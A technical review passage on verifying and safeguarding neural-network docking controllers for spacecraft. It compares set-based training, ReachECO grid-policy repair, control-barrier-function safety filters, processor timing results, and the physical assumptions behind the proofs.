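*Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wendl, Koller and colleagues, 2024) builds on a standard algorithm that trains two networks, the policy and a *critic*. The critic estimates the total future reward of taking a given action in a given state. Ordinary training adjusts the policy's weights to raise the critic's estimate for the policy's action.

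The set-based version surrounds each training state with a small box that extends ε in every direction. It pushes the box through the policy as a zonotope, which gives a set containing every command the policy could issue for a state in the box. In the simpler of their two variants, training then tries to raise this score:

Q(s, c) − (η/ε) · (ln w₁ + ln w₂ + …)

Q is the critic's estimate for state s and command c, where c is the centre of the set of commands. w₁, w₂ and so on are the set's widths along each axis, and η determines how heavily they count. Because the score uses the logarithms of the widths, halving a width improves the score by the same amount however narrow the set already is.

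*Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* (2024) introduced the underlying idea for neural networks in general. Each point in the output set gets its own correction towards the centre, so the set shrinks.

A smaller set of commands helps the verifier partly because the policy reacts less strongly to small changes in state. When the one-axis braking controller commanded −1.2 newtons of thrust for each metre per second of velocity, interval arithmetic widened the computed range by 10% a second, or a factor of 45 over 40 seconds. At −0.3 newtons for each metre per second, the range widens by 2.5% a second, or a factor of 2.7 over 40 seconds.

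Training on sets also reduces the verifier's approximation error, because w₁ and w₂ are the widths of the computed enclosure, not the true set. A ReLU unit adds no error if its input stays on one side of zero, where the function is a straight line. If the input ranges from −1 to 1, the tightest band between two parallel lines has an error of ±0.25, and halving the range halves the error. The score therefore rewards weights that keep inputs in narrow ranges or away from zero.

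The disadvantage is slower control. After 40 seconds, the deputy still has 36% of its starting velocity under the weak braking controller, compared with 1.5% under the strong one. Wendl and colleagues saw a similar trade-off with a simulated quadrotor, which reached its goal later after set-based training. Policies trained with their method could be verified under disturbances up to nine times as large as other training methods allowed. On the navigation task, the simpler variant took about 1.9 times as long to train as the standard method, and the fuller variant, which also passes sets through the critic, took about 5.3 times as long.

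Policies trained against deliberately misleading states, chosen one at a time, coped better with the kind of attack they had trained on, but their guaranteed performance was no better than that of ordinary policies. A verifier has to account for every disturbance in the set, so training against a few bad ones doesn't necessarily make a policy easier to verify.

Wendl and colleagues verified policies for navigation, balancing a pendulum and flying a quadrotor, but did not test docking, and the competition offers no docking policy trained on sets. For docking, the method would probably help most with the set growth that makes CORA fail. It can't enlarge the benchmark's small starting margin, and a policy that reacts weakly to the spacecraft's speed might brake too late at the tight corner.

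The score above covers only one decision at a time, but the growth happens over many. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) penalises the growth of the closed loop's reachable sets over several steps, and lengthens the horizon during training. *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training* (2026) applies set-based training to robot policies that use camera images. Passing sets through these large networks would build up error layer by layer, so the method freezes the front of the network and trains only the part behind a narrow connecting layer.

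### Redesigning the training task

Mandal and colleagues made docking easier to verify without training on sets. Besides shrinking the network, they started the deputy within 5 metres of the chief instead of 150 metres away. They also counted the deputy as docked only within 0.25 metres of the chief, half the real docking radius. A policy that learns to reach this smaller region can miss it slightly and still dock.

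They changed the reward for approaching as well. With d = |x| + |y| in metres, the policy earns any increase in

2 · 2^(−d/5) + 2 · 2^(−d/0.5)

The first term doubles with every 5 metres the deputy moves closer, and the second with every half-metre. Over an approach from d = 5, about 38% of this reward comes from the last half-metre, where the earlier policies made odd manoeuvres. The sum |x| + |y| also appears in the property to be proved, so training rewarded the same kind of progress that the verifier would check.

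These changes take little effort and need no new training algorithm. But Mandal and colleagues made them together, so their later proof doesn't show which ones mattered. The shorter starting distance also made the docking task easier, and they were still working on increasing the distance again.

### Policies with one command per cell

Kresse and colleagues choose a kind of policy that a verifier does not have to approximate. They call their method ReachECO, where ECO stands for *engineering change order*, a chip designer's term for a small correction to a finished circuit.

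The docking policy compares each of the four state variables with 161 thresholds. This divides each variable's range into 162 intervals and the state space into 162⁴ (about 689 million) *cells*. The policy gives the same thrust command for every state in a cell.

The policy computes each command instead of storing 689 million of them. The comparisons produce yes-or-no signals, which pass through two layers of 1,024 small lookup tables. Each table takes six signals and returns one. At the end, the policy counts the positive signals and converts the counts into thrusts. Ordinary gradient-based training can set the contents of the tables, and the finished policy is an exact digital circuit.

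For a box of states inside one cell, the verifier looks up the command. It then calculates which states can be reached from the box one second later, cuts the result along the cell boundaries and looks up the command for each piece.

This largely preserves the link between velocity and thrust that simple interval calculations lose. The velocity intervals are only about 0.006 m/s wide, so the fast and slow parts of a set each get the command for their own speed. The verifier can therefore represent sets as plain boxes and still limit their growth.

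The drawback is that the boxes multiply, because each piece may land across several cells and need cutting again. To limit this, the verifier merges all boxes that fall in the same cell into one larger box. Merging can create a false alarm, because the larger box may include states that no flight reaches. When a merged box appears unsafe, the verifier repeats the last step for the boxes that led to it, without merging. If the resulting boxes no longer appear unsafe, it stops merging in that cell at that time step.

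### Finding the command that caused a violation

Changing the last command before a violation may be too late. Kresse and colleagues' cruise-control task, in which a car must not hit the one ahead, illustrates this. The controller acts every 0.1 seconds and can change the closing speed by up to 10 m/s each time, far more than a real car's brakes can.

Suppose the car is 9 metres behind and closing at 40 m/s, and the policy never brakes. The gap falls to 5 metres, then to 1 metre, and the cars collide during the next step. ReachECO begins with the last state before the collision:

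- At 1 metre, full braking cannot prevent a collision within one step.
- At 5 metres, full braking leaves 1.5 metres after one step, and the cars collide during the second.
- At 9 metres, full braking leaves 5.5 metres, then 3, then 1.5. The car comes to rest relative to the other with 1 metre to spare.

The program therefore changes the command at 9 metres and those that follow. For each step it goes back, it requires one more safe step ahead, so that the new flight stays safe past the moment of the original violation.

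With boxes instead of single states, a command has to work for every state in the box. The resulting set may cover several cells, and the program needs a safe command for each of those too. If it gets back to the initial set without finding suitable commands, it returns "unknown".

The program also stores *losing* states, from which it has shown that no available command can prevent a violation. It can then immediately reject any command that leads to one of them. On a smaller version of the cruise-control task, this reduced the average time for verification and repair from 163 to 29 seconds. Giving the program the exact set of losing states from the start reduced the time to 3 seconds.

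### Combining the corrections into one patch

Separate corrections can conflict because a policy can assign only one command per cell. One flight may need strong braking in a cell where another flight needs a different command. ReachECO passes all the requirements to a constraint solver, which looks for a single assignment that meets them and stays close to the original policy. The solver has 60 seconds to improve an assignment, after which the program accepts the best one found.

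If no assignment works, the program looks for earlier corrections to the conflicting flights. If all the conflicting corrections already start in the initial set, the program can't go back any further and returns "unknown". After each successful repair, it recomputes the reachable sets, because a changed command can send the deputy into cells it didn't visit before.

Kresse and colleagues prove that the procedure always finishes and that any policy it certifies is safe, provided the reachability calculations are sound. They also prove a limited form of completeness. The procedure will find a certified policy if the search considers the commands of some policy that would pass the verifier's checks and the solver doesn't run out of time. It may miss a repair that needs a command outside its list of candidates.

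The final repair is a list of cells, each with a thrust correction that the patched policy adds when the state is in that cell. Since the original circuit already compares the state with every threshold, the patch can identify a cell from at most eight of the existing signals, two for each variable. The patch runs alongside the original circuit and adds no delay. It resembles a filter whose interventions engineers have worked out in advance.

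Retraining offers no such control over what changes. On the full cruise-control task, Kresse and colleagues compared several ways of fixing unsafe policies:

| Method | Given the exact losing states | Proved safe | Average time | States with a changed command |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReachECO | yes | yes | 2 s | 8% |
| Retraining a grid policy on its failures | yes | yes | 25 s | 97% |
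| Retraining a ReLU policy on its failures | yes | yes | 1,760 s | 48% |
| Patching a ReLU policy | yes | not checked | 88 s | 1% |
| ReachECO, trying only full braking | no | yes | 19 s | 13% |
| Retraining a ReLU policy with a safety reward | no | no | 47 s | 41% |

The patched ReLU policy changed least, but the verifier could not handle the patched network. That policy needed less correction because it was safer before patching than most of the grid policies. Retraining on failures eventually produced proofs, but it changed nearly every command of the grid policy. Small changes are valuable because they keep earlier simulation and hardware tests more relevant to the repaired policy.

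### The docking result

For docking, Kresse and colleagues trained three grid policies for 2 million steps each. The deputy could start with x and y each between 70 and 120 metres and each velocity component between −0.28 and 0.28 m/s. This range contains the competition's entire initial set and covers nearly twice its area.

They also required safety for much longer than 40 seconds. The deputy had to obey the speed rule until it entered the 0.7-metre square that Mandal and colleagues had used as the docking goal. The verifier followed the sets for more than 850 one-second steps, until all of them had reached the square, so the result covers arrival as well as safety.

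The proof includes the time between decisions. The equations are linear and the thrust is constant over each second, so the verifier can calculate the tightest box around the set at any given instant. It divides the second into ten segments, calculates the box at the middle of each one, and pads it by

r = (e^(|K|δ) − I) · z

K is the matrix of the equations of motion with the two thrusts added as variables that stay constant, and |K| is K with each entry replaced by its absolute value. I is the identity matrix, δ is half the length of a segment, and z lists the largest absolute value of each variable in the box. At full thrust, the padding is about 0.004 m/s for each velocity component. If a padded box appears to break the rule, the verifier repeats the check with 100 segments, which cuts the padding to a tenth of its size.

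When it needed a new command, ReachECO took its suggestion from a simple controller that flies towards the docking point at 0.15 m/s. The program certified all three policies:

| Policy | Safe simulated flights before repair | Cells changed | Reward before | Reward after | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grid policy 1 | 100% | 5 | 3.07 | 3.07 | 15 min |
| Grid policy 2 | 100% | 0 | 2.99 | 2.99 | 23 min |
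| Grid policy 3 | 75.9% | 3,309 | 3.00 | 3.06 | 65 min |
| Competition's tanh policy | 100% | not repaired | 3.10 | not repaired | not certified |

The flights in the second column started in the initial set. The times cover both verification and repair, which ran on a server with a graphics processor.

Almost a quarter of Policy 3's flights broke the rule before the repair. The repair made the policy safe and slightly raised its reward. After repair, the grid policies' rewards were 1% to 3% lower than that of the competition's policy, so restricting them to cells reduced performance only slightly.

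The 3,309 changed cells are less than 0.001% of the total, but this percentage understates the repair because most of the 689 million cells lie far from any flight that starts in the initial set. The patch also needed about 6,400 lookup tables, nearly as many as the 6,900 in the original controller. Most of the changes were near the docking region, where the speed limit is lowest. The competition's 40-second claim does not cover this region.

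Reachability analysis still kept the patch relatively small. Kresse and colleagues estimated that correcting every cell from which a single step could break the rule, including cells that no flight from the initial set could reach, would have required at least 87,000 extra lookup tables for each policy.

Policy 2 passed without repair. Much of the success therefore comes from using grid policies, which the verifier can evaluate exactly, rather than from the repair method.

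### What this means for the open benchmark

ReachECO has not solved the competition's docking benchmark, which requires a proof about one particular tanh network. Kresse and colleagues' proof is for different policies with a different architecture, although it uses the same equations of motion, speed rule and one-second hold, and covers a larger initial set for a longer time.

The result helps explain why that policy is hard to verify. The larger initial set includes the starts with the thinnest margin, and the proofs use the original nonlinear speed rule. Neither feature makes a proof impossible. The remaining difficulty is probably in bounding the tanh network tightly enough, although the network might also bring the spacecraft closer to the limit than the grid policies do.

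For an engineer who needs a verified docking policy but not a particular one, the ReachECO proof is a stronger result than the competition's partial proof. It covers four times as many velocity combinations and continues to docking. It also starts much farther out than Mandal and colleagues' chain of certificates, but it covers only one quadrant, while the chain covers every direction of approach.

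### What repair costs and where it may fail

The most immediate drawback of ReachECO is that the policy has to be a grid policy from the start. An engineer with a finished tanh network would have to train a replacement and then repeat any tests that depended on the old network.

Repair can also change commands that were already safe. The verifier uses over-approximations, so it may require a correction for a violation that no real flight could produce. In the car-steering task, every simulated drive was safe, but ReachECO still changed 39 cells before the proof succeeded. Simulated drives almost never visited some of those cells, so the changes there do little harm, but a looser verifier would require more changes.

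A long flight is manageable if mistakes show up quickly. Docking took more than 850 steps, but the search never had to go back more than two steps, and it went back two only 21 times. This is because the thrusters are strong compared with the braking the speed rule requires. With much weaker thrusters, the spacecraft would have to brake earlier, and the search would have to go back further.

That can quickly require too much computation. When the cruise-control task allowed starting distances of up to 100 metres, some repairs had to begin 11 or more steps before the violation. With 11 candidate commands at each step, there are about 285 billion possible 11-step sequences. The program could handle this only when it was limited to full braking or given the exact losing states in advance. Engineers can often supply such a shortcut for braking problems, but one may be harder to find when the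 safe response is less obvious.

Extra state variables are a bigger obstacle. Docking in three dimensions needs six variables for position and velocity, and dividing each into 162 intervals would produce a grid of about 18 trillion cells. The verifier examines only the cells that its sets reach, but the number of those cells can also rise steeply. Modelling the spacecraft's rotation would add more variables and make the equations nonlinear, so the exact formulas used for planar docking would no longer apply. Kresse and colleagues consider scaling to more dimensions the most important remaining challenge.

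## Using a runtime safety filter for the same docking task

Engineers can add a runtime filter even to the competition's tanh network, because at each decision the filter only has to check one proposed thrust in one known state. It doesn't have to bound the network's commands over a whole set of states.

### Four ways to build the filter

Dunlap and colleagues classify filters into four designs, based on how they intervene and how they recognise safe states. A *switching* filter replaces an unsafe command with the backup controller's command, while an *optimisation* filter changes the unsafe command as little as it can. Either type can be explicit or implicit. An *explicit* filter recognises safe states using a formula that engineers worked out in advance. An *implicit* filter simulates the backup controller from the current state during the flight and checks where it would take the spacecraft.

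The filter has to keep the deputy inside a *safe set* of states from which thrust within the limits can always prevent a violation. Outside that set, the deputy may obey the rule now but be unable to avoid breaking it later.

A switching filter predicts the state one step ahead under the policy's command, u_des, and then chooses:

thrust = u_des if the predicted state is in the safe set

thrust = the backup controller's command otherwise

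An explicit filter defines the safe set as all states where some function h is zero or more. For the speed rule, h can simply be the margin below the limit:

h = 0.2 + 2n√(x² + y²) − √(ẋ² + ẏ²)

An implicit filter defines the safe set as all states from which the backup controller would never break the rule. A flight computer can simulate only a finite stretch of flight, so simulation alone can't confirm that the rule will never be broken. The backup controller should therefore bring the deputy to a place where it can stay indefinitely. Dunlap and colleagues steer the deputy to one of the parking ellipses around the chief.

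An optimisation filter solves a small problem at every step:

minimise ‖u − u_des‖² over all thrusts u within the limits

subject to ḣ + α(h) ≥ 0

Here ḣ is the rate at which the margin changes. It depends linearly on the thrust, so the problem is a *quadratic program*, which computers solve quickly and reliably. The function α increases with h and equals zero when h is zero. At the edge of the safe set, where h = 0, the condition becomes ḣ ≥ 0, so the margin cannot shrink further. Inside the set it may shrink, but only at a limited rate. For example, if α(h) = kh, the margin after t seconds is at least its starting value times e^(−kt), so a margin that starts positive stays positive.

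The function h is a *control barrier function* if, at every state in the safe set, at least one thrust within the limits satisfies the condition. This requirement is much easier to meet than the one for the certificates that Mandal and colleagues trained, because their function had to improve under the policy's own command, while h only requires that a suitable command exists.

The implicit optimisation filter applies the same kind of condition at many points along the simulated backup flight. It also computes how a small change in the current state would shift each of those points, so it requires the most computation of the four designs.

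### Braking at the tightest corner

The benchmark's hardest starting state for verifiers is an easy case for a filter. The deputy is at (70, 70) metres with a velocity of (−0.28, −0.28) m/s, so it is flying straight at the chief. Its speed is 0.3960 m/s and the limit is 0.4033 m/s, which leaves a margin h of 0.0074 m/s.

If the thrusters are off, two effects change this margin:

- The limit falls by 2n × 0.3960 = 0.00081 m/s every second, because the deputy is getting closer.
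- The orbital term 3n²x slows the deputy by 0.00016 m/s every second.

The margin therefore shrinks by about 0.00066 m/s every second. To hold it steady, the thrusters have to slow the deputy by an extra 0.00066 m/s each second. For a 12-kilogram deputy, this takes 12 × 0.00066, or about 0.008 newtons, against the motion. The thrusters can supply 1 newton along each axis, which gives 1.41 newtons along this diagonal, about 180 times what is needed.

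The margin holds steady if the two thrusts, u₁ and u₂, sum to at least 0.011 newtons. If the policy commands (−0.4, 0.2), which sums to −0.2, an optimisation filter that holds the margin adds about 0.106 to each thrust and sends (−0.294, 0.306). This removes the part of the command that would speed the deputy up and keeps the part that pushes it sideways. A switching filter whose backup is full braking would discard both parts and send (1, 1).

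A more permissive filter, with α(h) = 0.1h, would let the deputy coast for now because it allows the margin to shrink by up to 0.00074 m/s every second at this state.

The filter can calculate the margin directly from the state it receives, so the thin margin that probably defeats JuliaReach costs it almost nothing.

### What still needs a proof on the ground

The filter's guarantee depends on several claims that engineers have to prove before flight. The most basic is that the thrusters are strong enough everywhere in the safe set. Dunlap and colleagues add up the worst cases. At distance R and speed v, the thrusters may need to overcome an orbital push of 3n²R and a Coriolis term of 2nv. They may also need to slow the deputy as fast as the speed limit falls, which takes another 2nv under the benchmark's rule. At 150 metres, the total is about a thirtieth of what the thrusters can supply.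 The true requirement is lower still because the Coriolis term doesn't change the deputy's speed.

The proof as printed in 2021 mistakenly compares the maximum thrust in newtons with an acceleration, without dividing by the deputy's mass. The 2021 version of the rule had a slope of 4n and applied out to 10 kilometres, where the formula requires about 0.29 m/s². A thrust of 1 newton on 12 kilograms gives only about 0.083 m/s², although the paper treats the condition as met. The error probably did no harm, because a separate limit of 10 m/s along each axis makes the speed rule redundant beyond about 4.2 kilometres. With the benchmark's slope of 2n, the corrected condition holds out to about 7 kilometres.

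The speed rule is unusually convenient because every state that obeys it is also safe. Most rules don't have this property. To keep the deputy outside a sphere around the chief, for instance, the filter has to limit the closing speed to what the thrusters can brake away in the remaining distance. Banker, Wozniak and colleagues (2026), in *Current state of the multi-agent multi-view experimental and digital twin rendezvous*, review barrier functions of this type for the same equations of motion. They use the acceleration left over after the worst orbital effects:

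a = F/m − 3n²r − 2nv

For the benchmark's deputy, this is about 0.082 m/s², so orbital effects reduce its braking acceleration by less than 2%. The same review uses the speed rule itself as a barrier function, without this adjustment.

If the filter enforces several rules at once, engineers also have to show that a single thrust command can satisfy them all. Otherwise, the quadratic program may have no solution when the filter is most needed.

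#### The time between decisions

The barrier condition holds at the instant the filter checks it, but the benchmark then keeps the thrust constant for a full second, which can be long enough for the deputy to break the speed limit. Suppose the deputy is at the same tight corner and the policy commands full thrust across its path, (−1, 1). At that instant the thrust doesn't change the deputy's speed, so a filter that holds the margin steady only needs to change the −1 to −0.99. But a second of this thrust adds about 0.12 m/s of sideways velocity. The deputy exceeds the speed limit after about 0.65 seconds and reaches 0.412 m/s by the end of the second.

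One remedy is to check the predicted state at the end of each one-second interval, as the switching rule does. The smallest correction then changes the command to about (−0.85, 1), and a buffer of 0.0001 m/s below the limit keeps the speed within it between checks. The other remedy is to run the filter more often than the policy. The unwanted gain in speed grows with the square of the holding time, so filtering ten times a second reduces the gain in each interval to about a hundredth of what it would be over a full second.

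Computation also takes time, during which the deputy keeps moving. Ogri, Owolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Compute-Constrained Safety Filters with Neuromorphic Event Triggering*, simulated a spacecraft approaching a target with a 0.05-second delay between measuring the state and applying the new thrust. An ordinary filter briefly violated the barrier condition, although the spacecraft stayed in the safe set in that run. A filter with a stricter condition, sized to cover the delay, never violated the barrier condition.

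The stricter condition works only if the thrusters have enough force in reserve, and in this example they barely did. By the paper's formula, the proof would not have held with a delay of 0.06 seconds.

Ogri and colleagues also reduced how often the filter runs. Two running totals track how close the current thrust is to violating the condition and how far it has drifted from what the main controller would do now. The filter computes a new thrust only when one total reaches a threshold. Over two minutes, it solved 142 quadratic programs instead of 2,401. Only 4 of these were for safety, and the rest kept the thrust close to the main controller's.

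If engineers prove these claims, the benchmark's speed rule holds from every state in the initial set, for the whole flight and not just 40 seconds, whatever the network commands. This assumes that the filter's equations and measurements match the real spacecraft.

### The 2021 comparison of the four designs

Dunlap and colleagues tested all four filter designs on docking in three dimensions, pairing each with a standard linear controller that was deliberately aggressive and did not account for the speed limits. The deputy began 9.85 kilometres from the chief at 0.866 m/s, and the simulation advanced in one-second steps. The controller broke the limits when unfiltered but stayed within them with any of the four filters.

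| Design | Behaviour near the limit | Relative computation time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Explicit switching | held the deputy exactly at the limit | 1.00 |
| Explicit optimisation | intervened earlier and never touched the limit | 3.25 |
| Implicit switching | flipped rapidly between the two controllers | 11.31 |
| Implicit optimisation | looked the same as explicit optimisation | 13.33 |

The times are averages over 100 simulations. The implicit designs are slow because they simulate the backup controller at every step. They simulated only 5 seconds ahead, which does not prove that the backup controller would satisfy the rule indefinitely, so they stayed safe in this test partly because the rule was easy to satisfy.

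Dunlap and colleagues recommend an explicit filter whenever engineers can find a formula for the safe set, as they can for the speed rule. Of the explicit designs, they prefer optimisation for real operations because it interferes less and handles several rules better. They prefer switching where computing power is scarce. The comparison of behaviour used only one starting state and one controller, which was not a neural network. It shows how each type of filter intervenes, but is weak evidence about how often a filter would override a trained policy.

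All four filters return control to the main controller as soon as its commands are safe again. Dunlap and colleagues place them within a series of fallbacks. If the filter is not enough or an operator wants to investigate odd behaviour, the spacecraft can switch to the backup controller and stay under its control, for instance on a parking ellipse. The last resort is the safe mode that spacecraft already have.

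### Timing on space processors

Relative times don't show whether a filter can keep up on a real flight computer. Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues tested this in *Space Processor Computation Time Analysis for Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance* (2024), using an inspection task with the same spacecraft mass, thrust and orbit as the docking benchmark. The neural controller also had two hidden layers of 256 tanh units. The filters enforced six constraints at once, including a speed limit of the same form as the docking rule.

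These are the results for a processor designed to tolerate some radiation, running each program separately on states known to be safe:

| Program | Typical time (ms) | Longest time (ms) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neural controller | 0.025 | 0.11 |
| Explicit optimisation filter | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| Implicit optimisation filter, 10-second steps | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Implicit optimisation filter, 1-second steps | 5.6 | 8.7 |
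| Discrete-time filter, 1-second step | 4.2 | 17,400 |
| Discrete-time filter, 10-second step | 8.8 | 60,000 |

The explicit filter takes about five times as long as the network but still uses a tiny fraction of the benchmark's one-second interval. The discrete-time filter checks the predicted state at the end of a step, which suits a one-second hold. However, its constraints are generally nonlinear in the thrust, so it needs a slower solver. That solver sometimes ran until the 60-second cut-off, which is too slow for use in flight.

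This favours running the explicit filter many times a second over running the discrete-time filter once. For the speed rule alone, an engineer could probably avoid the general solver. The velocity after one second is linear in the thrust, and the speed limit hardly depends on the thrust, so the permitted thrusts form nearly a disc, cut off by the thruster limits. The nearest permitted thrust can then be found with simple geometry.

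On three commercial processors, the explicit filter alone typically took between 3 and 7 milliseconds. These processors ran Python while the radiation-tolerant one ran C++, so the times don't show that the commercial chips are slower. Dunlap and colleagues conclude that every design except the discrete-time one can run ten times a second. Their tables mostly support this, but one explicit-filter run took 148 milliseconds, longer than the 100 available. Hobbs and colleagues later describe the maximum times in these tests as well below 2 milliseconds for most filters, which is too optimistic for the commercial processors.

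### Filters for close-proximity flight in 2026

Recent filters handle more realistic missions than planar docking. In *Safety-Guaranteed Imitation Learning from Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, Meinert, Baldauf and colleagues (2026) trained a neural policy to imitate a *model predictive controller*, which repeatedly plans several steps ahead and requires a lot of computation. The spacecraft flies around a target without entering a 10-metre sphere, then approaches through a cone that extends 3 degrees from its axis. The maximum acceleration is 0.082 m/s² along each axis, almost the same as in the docking benchmark.

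Thrust changes the spacecraft's position only indirectly, through its velocity, so Meinert and colleagues build the thrust limit into the barrier function:

H = h + |ḣ|ḣ / (2u_max)

If h is the distance to a forbidden region and the spacecraft is approaching it, ḣ is negative and the second term subtracts the distance needed to stop. The condition H ≥ 0 therefore leaves room to brake. In the tests, a predictive controller that used the plain position limit, without the stopping-distance term, reached a state where no thrust within its limits satisfied the constraint.

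The tests also show that the main controller still matters when a filter guarantees safety. A simple linear controller with a filter stayed safe, but it flew along the edge of the safe set with large corrections and rapidly changing thrust. The neural policy, trained with a penalty for violating the barrier condition, needed smaller corrections than a policy trained by imitation alone. On a 240 MHz microcontroller, the policy and filter together took at most 33 milliseconds of each 100-millisecond control interval.

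*Control Barrier Functions for Safe Free-Flying Robotic Spacecraft Operations* (Meinert, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to a spacecraft that grasps a tumbling target with a robot arm. It uses separate filters for the spacecraft's movement, its rotation and the arm. Moving one part disturbs the others, so each filter passes its final command to the next, which treats it as a known input. This keeps each quadratic program small and lets different teams develop the parts separately. The filters don't account for unknown disturbances, though simulations at various tumbling rates supported their safety.

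Other designs put the barrier conditions inside the main controller. *Fuel-Efficient Control Barrier Function-Embedded Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Spacecraft Rendezvous* (Çınar, Altunkaya and colleagues, 2026) applies them at every step of a predictive controller's plan for docking with a rotating target. The permitted approach corridor rotates with the target, and the controller narrows it as its prediction of the target's orientation becomes less certain. Planning ahead lets the spacecraft adjust before it reaches the edge of the corridor. *AI-Augmented Model Predictive Control for Safe and Adaptive Rendezvous and Proximity Operations* (2026) relies mainly on the constraints in its predictive controller and adds a barrier filter as an optional last layer.

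These two designs have no unverified network between the plan and the thrusters, so they solve a different problem. A separate filter is still the natural choice for a trained docking policy because it leaves the policy unchanged.

### Learned sets that include arrival

A safe set contains the states from which the deputy can avoid harm. A *reach-avoid set* contains only the states from which the deputy can also reach the goal within a given time. Engineers can compute such a set by dividing the state space into a grid, but this works only up to about five or six variables. A full docking model that includes rotation has 13 variables, so a grid with 51 points per variable would have about 10²² points.

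In *Neural Backward Reach-Avoid Tubes with MPC Supervision for High-Dimensional Systems* (2026), Thorup, Castelletto and colleagues trained a neural network to approximate the set instead. The network outputs a value for each state and time, and a value of zero or less means the spacecraft can dock safely in the time remaining. Training penalises the network for violating the equation that the exact values satisfy. This signal is weak in much of the state space, so training also uses example values from simulated flights by a predictive controller. Training extends the time horizon in stages, starting each new stage only when the network's values match new examples closely enough.

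In a planar version with six variables, Thorup and colleagues could compare the learned set with a grid calculation. The learned set included 81% of the states in the grid's set and wrongly included 0.15% of those outside it, the more important error for safety. A set learned with ordinary reinforcement learning included 96% of the states in the grid's set but also 59% of those outside it. The grid calculation also has errors, so some of the disagreements may come from the grid rather than the network.

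A controller based on the learned values then flew 10,000 simulated dockings of each version:

| Model | Docked | Collided | Ran out of time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 variables | 99.94% | 0.01% | 0.05% |
| 13 variables | 98.88% | 0.58% | 0.54% |

These are good results for such a hard problem, but Thorup and colleagues have tested the learned sets without proving them correct. They list verifying the network as future work. The model also assumes no disturbances and a target that doesn't tumble.

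The 58 collisions in the larger model happened even though the controller had a safety filter. That filter used another learned set, so it was also unproven. Some of the flights may have started in states where a collision was already unavoidable, because the starts came from the whole state space. Even so, using a learned set in a filter makes the spacecraft's safety depend on an unverified network again. The planar speed rule does not need a learned set, because a one-line formula gives the safe set exactly.

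### Why the filter does not guarantee arrival

The filter doesn't intervene if the policy stops the deputy short of the chief or lets it drift slowly away, because the filter's condition doesn't require the deputy to get closer.

The smallest network that Mandal and colleagues tested always kept to the speed limit but rarely docked, so a filter enforcing that limit would not have changed its flights. The next larger network always docked but usually broke the limit. A filter would correct its speed, but the corrected flights would differ from the ones tested, so the docking record would no longer apply.

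The speed rule doesn't prevent docking, because the limit never falls below 0.2 m/s. A deputy can always keep moving towards the chief, but whether it does depends on the policy. Hobbs and colleagues add that training with a filter can make the policy worse. If the reward doesn't penalise interventions, the policy learns to rely on the filter in risky states instead of behaving safely itself.

In their imitation-learning filter, Meinert and colleagues give the quadratic program a second, soft condition that favours thrusts bringing the spacecraft towards its destination. If this condition conflicts with safety, the program relaxes it and incurs a penalty, so the filter encourages arrival but doesn't guarantee it.

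Guaranteeing that the spacecraft docks requires designing the controller for arrival from the start. Breeden and Panagou (2021) did this in *Guaranteed Safe Spacecraft Docking with Control Barrier Functions* for a spacecraft subject to limited but unknown disturbances. They define docking as entering a small region, because disturbances prevent the spacecraft from settling at an exact point. Their safety condition always allows for the worst disturbance, so it usually keeps the spacecraft further from the edge of the safe set than necessary, which could prevent docking. Their controller accounts for this, and they prove that it stays safe and docks in finite time. An engineer who adds a filter to an existing neural policy has no such proof and needs separate evidence that the policy and filter together reach the chief.

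## What the guarantees assume about the real spacecraft

Engineers prove both the policy and the filter safe for a mathematical model, and the guarantees carry over only as far as the real spacecraft behaves like that model. The docking benchmark's model, as Sasaki and colleagues define it, has no disturbances, sensor errors or delays. An engineer should check the assumptions in roughly this order, starting with the equations that every other calculation uses:

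| Assumption | Effect on the offline proof if it fails | Effect on the filter if it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear orbital motion | very small at this range | very small at this range |
| No disturbance | errors can build up over the whole flight | errors build up only until the next check |
| Exact position and velocity | the start may lie outside the initial set, and every command may be wrong | the filter miscalculates the margin |
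| Ideal thrusters | each command has a different effect | a correction may be too weak |
| No command delay | the old thrust lasts too long | the correction arrives late |
| Motion in a plane, no rotation | the proof needs more variables | the speed rule extends easily, but thrust may point the wrong way |
| Exact arithmetic | the network on board may differ from the verified one | a small buffer usually covers it |

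### Orbital motion and disturbances

The linear equations leave out terms that grow with the square of the separation. By a rough calculation, these terms are about 10⁻⁸ m/s² at 150 metres, so over 40 seconds they change the deputy's velocity by less than a millionth of a metre per second.

A non-circular orbit matters more. If the chief's height varies by about 145 kilometres over each orbit (an eccentricity of 0.01), the deputy's acceleration changes by up to about 0.00001 m/s². That could add 0.0005 m/s in 40 seconds, still small compared with the benchmark's starting margin of 0.007 m/s.

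Çınar and colleagues tested this assumption by running their predictive controller, which plans with the linear equations, for 400 seconds in a simulator with nonlinear relative motion. The spacecraft stayed inside its approach corridor throughout. This is only one scenario, but the result agrees with the calculation.

Disturbances are a bigger concern. A steady unmodelled force of 0.01 newtons, 1% of full thrust, would add 0.0008 m/s to the deputy's velocity every second, or 0.033 m/s over 40 seconds if nothing opposed it. The one-axis braking controller, which removes 10% of the velocity each second, would hold the effect to about 0.008 m/s. The effect on an offline proof therefore depends on how the policy responds, so the verifier has to add the disturbance to its sets every second.

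The competition's unicycle benchmark includes a bounded error in the acceleration. JuliaReach models this error as an unknown constant, so its proof doesn't cover an error that changes during the drive. An engineer who adds a disturbance to the docking problem should check whether the tool covers changing disturbances or only constant ones.

A filter handles the same 0.01-newton force more easily because it reads the new state at every check. It needs 0.01 newtons of thrust in reserve, and a speed buffer of about 0.001 m/s if it runs once a second. But the engineer still needs a bound on the force. A *disturbance observer* can reduce this uncertainty by estimating the force from the difference between predicted and measured motion. *Spacecraft Safe Robust Control Using Implicit Neural Representation for Geometrically Complex Targets* (2025) combines an observer with a barrier function. In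 a simulated approach with external disturbances, the barrier value stayed positive, and each control step took under 10 milliseconds to compute.

### A bound on the effect of thrust disturbances

*Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026) proves a different kind of claim about docking. It keeps the benchmark's mass, orbit and one-second control period but replaces the policy. A standard linear controller supplies most of the control input, and a tanh network with two hidden layers of 256 units adds a bounded correction.

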